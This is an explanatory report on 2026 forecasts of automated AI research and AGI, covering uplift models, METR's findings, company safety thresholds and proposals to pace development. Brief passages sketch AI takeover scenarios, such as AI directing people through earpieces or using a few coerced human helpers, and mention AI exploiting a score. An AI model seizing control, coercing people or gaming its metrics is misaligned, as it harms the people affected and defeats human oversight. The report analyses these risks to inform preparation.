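AI could take over the world much earlier than that, because it could rule people and leave the physical work to them. Lee imagines a society in which AI makes all the important decisions and tells people what to do through earpieces. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it, but thinks it would be possible in theory at least a decade before robots could replace them. Automated research is the better warning of this kind of takeover, and of new cyberattacks and engineered diseases, which depend more on knowledge than on factories.

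Industrial growth matters more when the danger depends on quantity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that an economy a thousand times larger could make a thousand times as many nuclear warheads. Small drones are an exception, since one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar.

The balance of power between countries could also depend on who builds fastest. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start makes four times as much as its rival. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that authoritarian governments might have an advantage because they can make people consume less and can ignore environmental rules. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI but still become the dominant industrial power. A forecaster who watched only the leading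 AI companies would miss this. Binder also worries about power within countries, since a government that no longer needed its people as taxpayers or soldiers would have less reason to listen to them.

Which milestone matters more for a benefit depends on what limits that benefit now. Automated research could bring new mathematics and better software without new factories. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. New medicines fit neither milestone well, because even if AI designed a drug in an afternoon, finding out whether it was safe could still take years.

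Cotra suggests measuring progress between automated research and full self-sufficiency by counting how many people AI still needs. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. If that fell to a few thousand, an AI trying to take over would need only a small number of willing or coerced helpers, even though it would still be far from self-sufficient by her definition. Anyone tracking the number would first have to work out which jobs people still do in the supply chain, from mines to data centers.

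## How much do forecasts of automated AI research depend on its definition, and what do they say?

Forecasters have more data for predicting automated AI research than for predicting AGI, because they can extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, how much customers pay for it and how long a task it can finish. But automated AI research is almost as hard to define as AGI, and in 2026 some of the best-known forecasts of it moved by more than a year within a few months.

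### How far a definition can move the date

A change of definition matters more when the event seems close. Switching to a definition that takes three years longer to meet makes little difference to a forecast of powerful AI in 2060, but it turns a forecast of two years into one of five. This is why Cotra (2026) warned in *Six milestones for AI automation* that a new definition can double or triple a near-term median forecast.

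Her own forecasts from April 2026 fit the warning. She forecast that AI would automate AI research in about two years if that meant adequacy, or about five if it meant supremacy.

The grades above parity may be much closer together. In March 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave a 30% chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028 and about a 26% chance of full automation, which he defined as the point where firing all the humans would slow progress by only about 5%. Full automation is much more demanding, since at parity losing its people could still slow a company by more than half, yet his probability for it was only about four points lower. Presumably he expects progress after parity to be so fast that full automation soon follows. Someone who expects the last few tasks to take years longer to automate would give the two milestones very different dates.

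Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, gave a probability of at least 60% for the same deadline, more than twice Greenblatt's figure. Some of that gap is real disagreement, but some comes from the wording. Clark's forecast is for an AI that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", with no condition on how quickly. An AI that needed three years to build a slightly better model would qualify, even though a company that relied on it would progress much more slowly than before. His forecast also contains two dates, because he expects somebody to demonstrate this with a small model before anyone does it with a leading one.

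Even people who agree on which ability matters may be forecasting different events. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), lists six things that "timelines" can refer to, including the date when an AI with certain abilities exists, the date when humans no longer play a real part in AI research, and the date when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. For example, a cautious company might keep people in charge of its research for another year after it has an AI that could do all of it.

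Forecasts also differ in whether they allow for non-technical slowdowns, such as regulation. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were explicitly assuming there would be none. Greenblatt's figures allow for ordinary regulation but mostly not for an aggressive attempt to slow AI down. Two people who agree about the technology could therefore publish different dates. If governments did slow AI down, nobody could tell whether a forecast that assumed no slowdown had been right.

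### Is the Automated Coder well defined?

The Automated Coder milestone depends on a choice that no company will ever face, between keeping all its human software engineers and keeping all its AI coding tools. A reader of the AI Futures Project's April update pointed this out and added that imagining the choice doesn't help much, because a company that gave up either would probably fall behind its rivals and fail. The answer would be obvious only once the engineers had become nearly useless, long after AI had reached the milestone. The reader argued that if Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed about whether AI had reached it, they would have no way to tell who was right.

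The project conceded the weaknesses and asked for a better idea, since the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse. Another reader suggested watching for when a company's spending on AI reaches a certain fraction of its payroll. An accountant could check this, but spending reflects how much a company values AI alongside its engineers, which may have little to do with whether AI could replace them.

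AGI milestones have the same problem. TED-AI has to match top experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks. A third reader compared this to predicting when a spaceship will go almost as fast as light, since 99% of light speed is much harder to reach than 98%. Greenblatt worries that the project's test for TED-AI, which uses remote jobs, is weaker than its forecasters intended. He also requires the AI to beat human experts in every reasonably important field of research that people can do remotely.

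A company can avoid the vagueness by choosing its own test, but then outsiders have to trust the company. OpenAI defined, measured and graded its own "research intern" goal. Anthropic's safety policy sets a numerical threshold: AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that it already had. Having a numerical threshold narrowed the disagreement to whether Anthropic had just met it or was about to.

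### A simple model of the date

The AI Futures Project's favorite method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters subtract 1 and extrapolate what remains. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a version with three inputs. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were:

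1. Coding uplift is 2x now, so uplift minus 1 is 1.
2. Uplift minus 1 doubles every five months.
3. AI becomes an Automated Coder when uplift reaches 20x, so uplift minus 1 has to reach 19.

The amount of uplift above 1x doubles every five months, so total uplift rises from 2x to 3x, then 5x, 9x, 17x and 33x. Growing that amount from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or about 4.2 doublings. That is about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

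In the full version of the model, the median threshold is 32x instead of 20x. The forecasters think the true figure is a little lower, because the full model leaves out the possibility of using AI for coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people. The choice between the two figures makes little difference to the date. The table shows the effect of changing one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time.

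| Changed input | Time to Automated Coder | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Threshold of 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 34 months | June 2029 |

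The best argument for the method is that forecasters who disagree about exactly what counts as an Automated Coder will still get nearly the same date, because uplift is growing so fast by then. The date depends much more on today's uplift and how fast it is growing, which people can at least try to measure.

Forecasters do not yet have good measurements of how much AI raises researchers' productivity. An experiment by METR found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought this estimate was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4x in the spring of 2026. Kokotajlo settled on 2x partly because Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labor as a whole, and the uplift for coding should be higher.

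There is even less evidence for the doubling time. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about three and a half months because the later survey concerned an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who sensed that uplift was growing more slowly.

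Lifland and colleagues argue that exaggeration won't affect the trend much if employees always exaggerate by the same amount. But part of the apparent growth from 1.25x to 4x could come from asking different people and averaging their answers differently. The 1.25x was the median answer in a group selected from the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4x was a geometric mean from a later survey.

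In the full model, help from AI also speeds up AI progress, and uplift minus 1 doubles faster as AI takes over more of the coding. In August, Kokotajlo's overall median forecast for the Automated Coder was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple version's estimate.

### Time horizons and revenue

The project's original method used METR's time horizon, which is easier to measure than uplift, but nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the required horizon, at an 80% success rate, was tasks that take a person one year, while Lifland's was 125 years. Compared with Kokotajlo, Lifland thought an Automated Coder would have to be more reliable and would face longer tasks. They also counted the time differently when many people work on a task in parallel.

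That one disagreement moved the model's date from October 2028 to December 2029. A factor of 125 is about seven doublings, which would take 31 months at Lifland's estimate of 4.5 months per doubling. They take only 14 months in the model because it allows for each doubling to be faster than the last, and people strongly disagree about how much faster to expect.

Forecasters can also change the requirement after setting it. Kokotajlo lowered his from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That may have been a sensible response to evidence, but it means a new model can bring the forecast date closer both by scoring higher on the scale and by persuading a forecaster to lower the requirement.

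By 2026, AI time horizons were also becoming hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. AI could do nearly all of METR's test tasks by then, so few were hard enough to tell strong models apart. The time horizon also depends on the kind of task. Greenblatt thought it was about 20 times as long for software that is easy to check and needs few new ideas as for METR's tasks, when he had expected it to be only about four times as long. On ordinary tasks from inside AI companies, he thought it was two or three times shorter than on METR's.

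The third method uses revenue. The leading AI developer's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall score for AI models. The forecasters guess how much a company would earn when it first reached the Automated Coder, then work out when its models would be good enough to earn that much. Revenue is public and hard to fake, but it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers. For example, a company could double its sales by serving the same model to more people.

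Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, and the forecasters assumed that growth would slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, revenue grew at a pace of a little over fourfold a year. It had more than doubled in the quarter before that, so extrapolating from any single quarter would give a badly wrong forecast.

Forecasts based on uplift, horizons and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weak evidence because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing beliefs. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results when he set his uplift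 inputs.

The medians also don't show how unsure the forecasters are. In August, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070. He makes his forecasts later than his models' forecasts to allow for undiscovered mistakes. An earlier model predicted December 2028 for a similar milestone when his own median was 2030, and he thinks 2030 now looks closer to the truth. The third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% because 70% seemed too confident to him.

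### The November revision

Less than three months later, the forecasters moved their dates much earlier, mostly because of METR's investigation at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This implied that the last year's progress would have taken about two years at the old pace.

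In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) counted only the part of the speed-up that METR attributed to AI, and estimated that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets. All of the forecasters now expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development much. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

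They also now described the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers with no AI. Like the description of the Automated Coder, this one has the weakness of depending on a choice between people and machines that no company will ever have to make.

The November update estimated the date in several ways:

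- Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the growth in how much each extra point of capability speeds up research gives July or December 2027.
- Extending the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration gives a median of February 2027.

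The February date is the least trustworthy. If a model gave an event less than a 4% chance, the few simulated runs that include it are the model's most extreme, and they may have produced it for the wrong reasons. When the forecasters also required the runs to show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the dates moved later. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and had not reached firm conclusions about why the model had been wrong.

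Cotra's analysis shows how much a twofold acceleration would imply about uplift:

1. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If faster progress in algorithms alone doubled the overall pace, algorithms must have been improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. She uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
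3. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labor, perhaps 10 times as much in all.

Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12x, close to her result. In Kokotajlo's August model, coding uplift would have reached only about 2.5x by November. If it was really 10x, uplift minus 1 would be 9 and would have to double only about once more to reach 19, and the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2027.

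But with METR's lower figure of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, Cotra's first two steps give a labor uplift of only about 3x, close to what Kokotajlo's model had predicted. By that estimate, AI progress in November was roughly on schedule, and the forecasters had little reason to move their dates by a year. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the difference, which are that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

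The twofold figure probably deserves more weight than the public numbers alone justify, because METR also saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted to avoid helping other developers. But METR writes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside forecasters were therefore changing their dates based on a judgment they couldn't check.

Mowshowitz thought the change was in the right direction but that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought forecasters should have changed their forecasts months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast their own research was going.

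### The forecasts side by side

The table gives each forecast with its milestone and the month the forecaster made or published it. Forecasts from the AI Futures Project assume no deliberate slowdown.

| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median November 2027 |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median January 2029 |
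| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median January 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that can build its successor alone | At least 60% by end of 2028 |
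| Cotra | Spring 2026 | Adequacy in AI research | Within a couple of years |
| Cotra | Spring 2026 | Parity in AI research | Median early 2030 |
| Cotra | Spring 2026 | Supremacy in AI research | Within a year of parity |
| Greenblatt | March 2026 | Parity in AI research | 30% by end of 2028, median early 2031 |
| Greenblatt | March 2026 | Full automation of AI research | About 26% by end of 2028 |
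| Greenblatt | March 2026 | TED-AI | Median around mid-2034 |

The spring forecasts are probably out of date. Cotra wrote in November that METR's findings, taken at face value, implied much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, and called the findings the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years.

Forecasts for the Automated Coder have moved much earlier, even though it is supposed to be easier to forecast than AGI. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. In April it was mid-2028, and in August it was November 2027. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030 over the same period. Forecasters who keep revising in the same direction have probably been too slow to learn from the evidence, though a few quarters is a short record.

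These forecasters disagree less than the AI academics whose median dates for two kinds of AGI were 69 years apart. This is partly because the forecasters know one another's work and most of them already expected powerful AI soon. A survey asking academics about automated AI research might well produce a similarly wide spread.

### How far apart are automated research and AGI?

A separate forecast of automated research is most useful if the forecaster also estimates how long AGI will take afterward. Subtracting the median date for automated research from the median date for AGI exaggerates the gap. Greenblatt's medians for parity in AI research and for TED-AI are about three and a half years apart, but assuming parity arrives before 2035, his median estimate of the time between them is only about 1.75 years.

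The median forecasts for automated research and AGI can be further apart than the median time between the two events. Suppose automated research is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 6 years, and AGI is equally likely to take another 1, 2 or 6 years after that. The median for each step is 2 years. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, so the median for AGI is 7 years. Subtracting the medians gives a gap of 5 years, though the median gap is 2, because a long delay in either step is enough to make AGI late.

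Greenblatt also expects a shorter gap if automated research comes early, for example with parity in mid-2028, because whatever makes AI progress fast before the milestone would probably keep it fast afterward.

In the AI Futures Project's model, the gap between the Automated Coder and superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves. In April, Kokotajlo's median estimate of how much taste improves with each year of ordinary progress was 3.0, and Lifland's was 2.1. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the model's gap is one year using his estimate and 1.75 years using Lifland's.

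*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether taste is a single skill. Taste includes knowing whether a gain in a small experiment will carry over to a large model, and whether a better score will make the model more useful in practice. An AI can practice the first kind of prediction because a larger run soon shows whether it was right. Whether a better score means a more useful model may become clear only after months of use, and will be harder to judge if an AI has learned to exploit the score.

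If both parts of taste improve at the pace the AI Futures Project assumes, ronbodkin's model predicts TED-AI in June 2027. If one part, judgment about real usefulness, improves a sixth as fast, the predicted date moves to February 2029. Both paces are guesses, and no coding benchmark can test the assumption behind the 20-month difference.

In the November forecasts, the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 and TED-AI has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so the forecasters must expect only months between the two milestones in many cases. Someone who waited for automated research before preparing for AGI would have almost no time left under these forecasts, but nearly two years under Greenblatt's.

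### What experts and superforecasters expected

In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 18 people whether automating AI research would lead to a rapid acceleration. Eight had experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and ten were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting other kinds of events.

The survey's main question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. This would be a threefold acceleration. The survey then asked how the answer would change if AI first reached certain levels of ability.

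| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some much more skeptical |

METR concluded that watching whether AI can do month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement on this question, because considering that condition brought the groups' answers so close together. But the experts hardly changed theirs. They thought a threefold acceleration was unlikely even after AI could beat people at such projects, and likely only once a panel agreed that AI could replace those people. Headline writers might call either condition "automated AI research", but the experts' answers suggest they thought getting from the first to the second would take a great deal more work.

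The participants considered shorter tasks even less informative. Neither group thought it would mean much if AI beat people at day-long research tasks, since many participants expected that to happen by 2027 anyway.

The groups disagreed much more about what an acceleration would do to the world. The survey covered four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster as bad as Covid. The experts' medians were above 18% for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' figures, but the gap remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were divided about that. They also doubted that AGI would change energy use so quickly, because of physical barriers and human intervention.

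Eighteen people are too few to show what experts generally believe, and METR warns that some of the medians are fragile because individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Some participants also seem to have interpreted the questions differently, despite careful wording.

The question is still open. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027, so AI would have to progress at an average of three times the old pace over 2027 and 2028. METR's estimate for Anthropic in 2026 was about two times, though against a different baseline, so the superforecasters' 8% seems too low.

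### Why new data may not settle the disagreement

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a closed workshop on automated AI research for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that new data might not show which group was right, because each could explain away evidence that seemed to favor the other.

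For example, AI at the time was bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign that it lacked general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could reply that it only needed better software tools to catch up quickly. Similarly, someone who expects an explosion will think each newly automated task helps automate the next. A skeptic may think AI is automating the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so rapid progress only means it will reach the harder ones sooner.

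The workshop's participants had different pictures of how automation would go. They considered an explosion, a fizzle, a limit set by the tasks AI can't do, and a less familiar picture called the "expanding pie". In this last picture, AI keeps taking over tasks, but researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that only people can do. Progress could then be very fast without ever making human researchers unnecessary.

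METR's November findings tested this pessimism about evidence, with mixed results. Lifland had forecast the Automated Coder for 2030 and within three months thought a more demanding milestone was likely in 2027, so data can change the mind of someone who builds models and commits to numbers in advance. But METR's conclusion concerned well-specified tasks, on which skeptics expect AI to do well before it gets stuck, so they could accept every figure METR published without changing their forecast.

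Stronger evidence would come from what researchers do once companies have automated a large share of their research. The expanding pie view would look right if the researchers kept moving to new kinds of work and wrong if they ran out of things to do. Toner and colleagues also suggest tracking how well AI learns new tasks from little data, which would help show whether an AI that can do AI research will soon be able to do other things.

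They arrange the work as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. At the start of 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, though P-Zero's test of research taste has since covered part of the third. Because AI might show little sign of mastering the top rung until shortly before full automation, they propose measuring how long AI takes to get from each rung to the next, which would give forecasters some idea of when it will reach the top.

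## Which decisions by companies and governments now depend on this milestone?

A milestone matters in practice if someone has to act when it is reached. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026, that it had met the automated-research threshold in its safety policy. OpenAI and Google have similar thresholds, and several people have proposed laws that would slow AI development at about this point.

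### The thresholds at three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five). The second is that the company sees or expects AI progress at twice its old rate, plausibly because of automation. For this second test, the old rate must have lasted at least three generations of models, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

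Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If chips and algorithms each contribute a threefold improvement in an ordinary year, effective compute grows ninefold. At twice the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 defines two levels of AI research ability, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. AI reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research. Either a superhuman AI research scientist would show this, or the development of a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

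Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) also has critical levels for AI research. In the September 2025 version, a model reached one level if it had sped up AI progress substantially beyond its past rate, and the other if it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a roughly competitive cost.

| Company | What meets the threshold | How the company judges | What follows |
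|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace the research staff, or AI progress doubles | Trends across models, and forecasts | More security and monitoring, and outside review |
| OpenAI, High | A very good assistant for every researcher | Evaluations, with advice from an internal safety group | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI scientist, or progress five times as fast | The same | Safeguards during development, or a halt |
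| Google | AI greatly speeds up AI progress, or could replace a research team | Tests, and Google's own experience of using AI | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or risky internal use |

If AI tripled the pace of progress, Anthropic would be well past its threshold, but OpenAI could still be below the speed required by its definition of "Critical".

Google counts its own experience as evidence because it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder to automate AI research. For weapons or cyberattacks, it has to assume that outsiders may get more out of a model than its testers did.

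The companies differ most on whether development has to stop. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development even if it never plans to release the model. Google requires safeguards before external release or high-risk internal use, but for further development it requires only security for the model itself. This exemption is odd because the danger would arise during development, although large-scale research by AI would presumably count as high-risk internal use.

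Anthropic's commitment to delay development depends on its rivals. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic has not yet matched them. If some competitors are close behind and careless about safety, Anthropic does not commit to a delay, but it may still choose to delay.

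The first version of the policy, from 2023, was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it committed Anthropic to pause if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic still weakened its promise about nine months before it met the threshold.

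### What Anthropic did when it met its threshold

Anthropic based its November decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR (2026) also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. So the threshold took effect before full automation, when a warning is most useful.

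Anthropic has several plans for this milestone. It aims for what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behavior by staff or AI systems. It also plans to do unconventional security research, test its models' goals more thoroughly, and write reports for review by at least one outside expert.

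Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding. A developer should be able to argue strongly that neither thieves working for a powerful state nor a malicious insider, even the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic won't commit to meeting this standard unilaterally. In its November filing, it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

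By the end of the month, Anthropic had gone further and put off the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. It used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said the delay was voluntary and that no incident had prompted it. The policy probably didn't require the delay, since Anthropic has close competitors.

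### Proposals to slow the loop

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause AI development if models began to build their successors. It gave few details beyond a loose comparison with treaties on nuclear missiles. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine.

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down, which is less than a pause. In a comment quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth compared a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least unless the driver could turn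 it off. Another commenter liked the idea but did not know how anyone would measure the speed limit.

In September, OpenAI called for compulsory public tracking of progress toward recursive self-improvement, but not for a slowdown. Companies could presumably start by reporting the kind of figures OpenAI had just published on its agents' work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further that day. Kahn reports that he wanted companies' safety frameworks to become compulsory, enforced by auditors, government agencies and international bodies, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until then. But he also saw a strong argument for training smarter models quickly, because people will need them for defense.

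In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the general pace of development. Only the speed limits apply directly to automated research. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen.

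A fixed wait has a larger effect when companies develop models faster. If a company takes six months to produce each model, a 60-day wait makes the cycle about a third longer. If automated research cut the cycle to two weeks, the same wait would make it more than five times as long. This is presumably why Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's reaction from getting out of control.

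A waiting period would have a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wrote in September could greatly reduce the risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach the most dangerous abilities, and six 14-day waits add up to only 12 weeks.

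The two weeks may still be useful, because Anthropic's rule bars a new model only from research on making AI more capable, so the model could work on safety in that time. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes a test on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given about the same amount of time. The delay also gives staff a chance to find out whether they can trust a model before it helps train its successor. But two weeks is too short to do much about a takeoff that lasts a year.

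### What the law requires

No law in force appears to attach any consequence to automated AI research. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it covers dangers from models that a company uses only internally. But it defines catastrophic risk by the harm a model might do, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, and it doesn't list speeding up AI research.

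The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, lists the ability to automate AI research among the abilities that companies should consider when they look for risks. But the four risks that companies must always assess are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, has risk tiers for the same four. Automated research could be relevant to loss of control, but it has no tier of its own. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

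The thresholds for research are therefore mostly promises companies have made to themselves. Securities law has had some effect, because a company selling shares can't mislead investors about its risks. Zinner found Anthropic's decision in its share prospectus but found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

US federal AI legislation has largely stalled, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. The White House has so far preferred encouragement, and according to Amodei, its Accord on Super Intelligence supports steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators.

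### AGI as a trigger

A large amount of money depended on the term "AGI" in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, because OpenAI's board could limit Microsoft's access to new technology by declaring AGI. The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test for AGI, which required OpenAI's systems to be capable of earning about $100 billion in profit. This test is measurable, but it has little to do with intelligence.

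In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models made after AGI. Some research rights and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft still depended on the panel's decision. In April 2026 the companies revised the contract again so that the payments continue until 2030 whatever progress OpenAI makes, which left little in the contract that depended on a declaration of AGI.

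OpenAI could have gained by declaring AGI early. Microsoft would have lost, and it had the bargaining power to demand an independent judge. A company that announces it has met a research threshold mostly takes on burdens, so it has a reason to announce late. The people a late announcement would harm are outside the company and have no contract with it.

### Who decides, and what the thresholds miss

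Critics of all three frameworks object that the companies judge themselves. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity in its GPT-5.5 report, but none for self-improvement. OpenAI also hadn't defined which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April update, similarly finds that the framework relies on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

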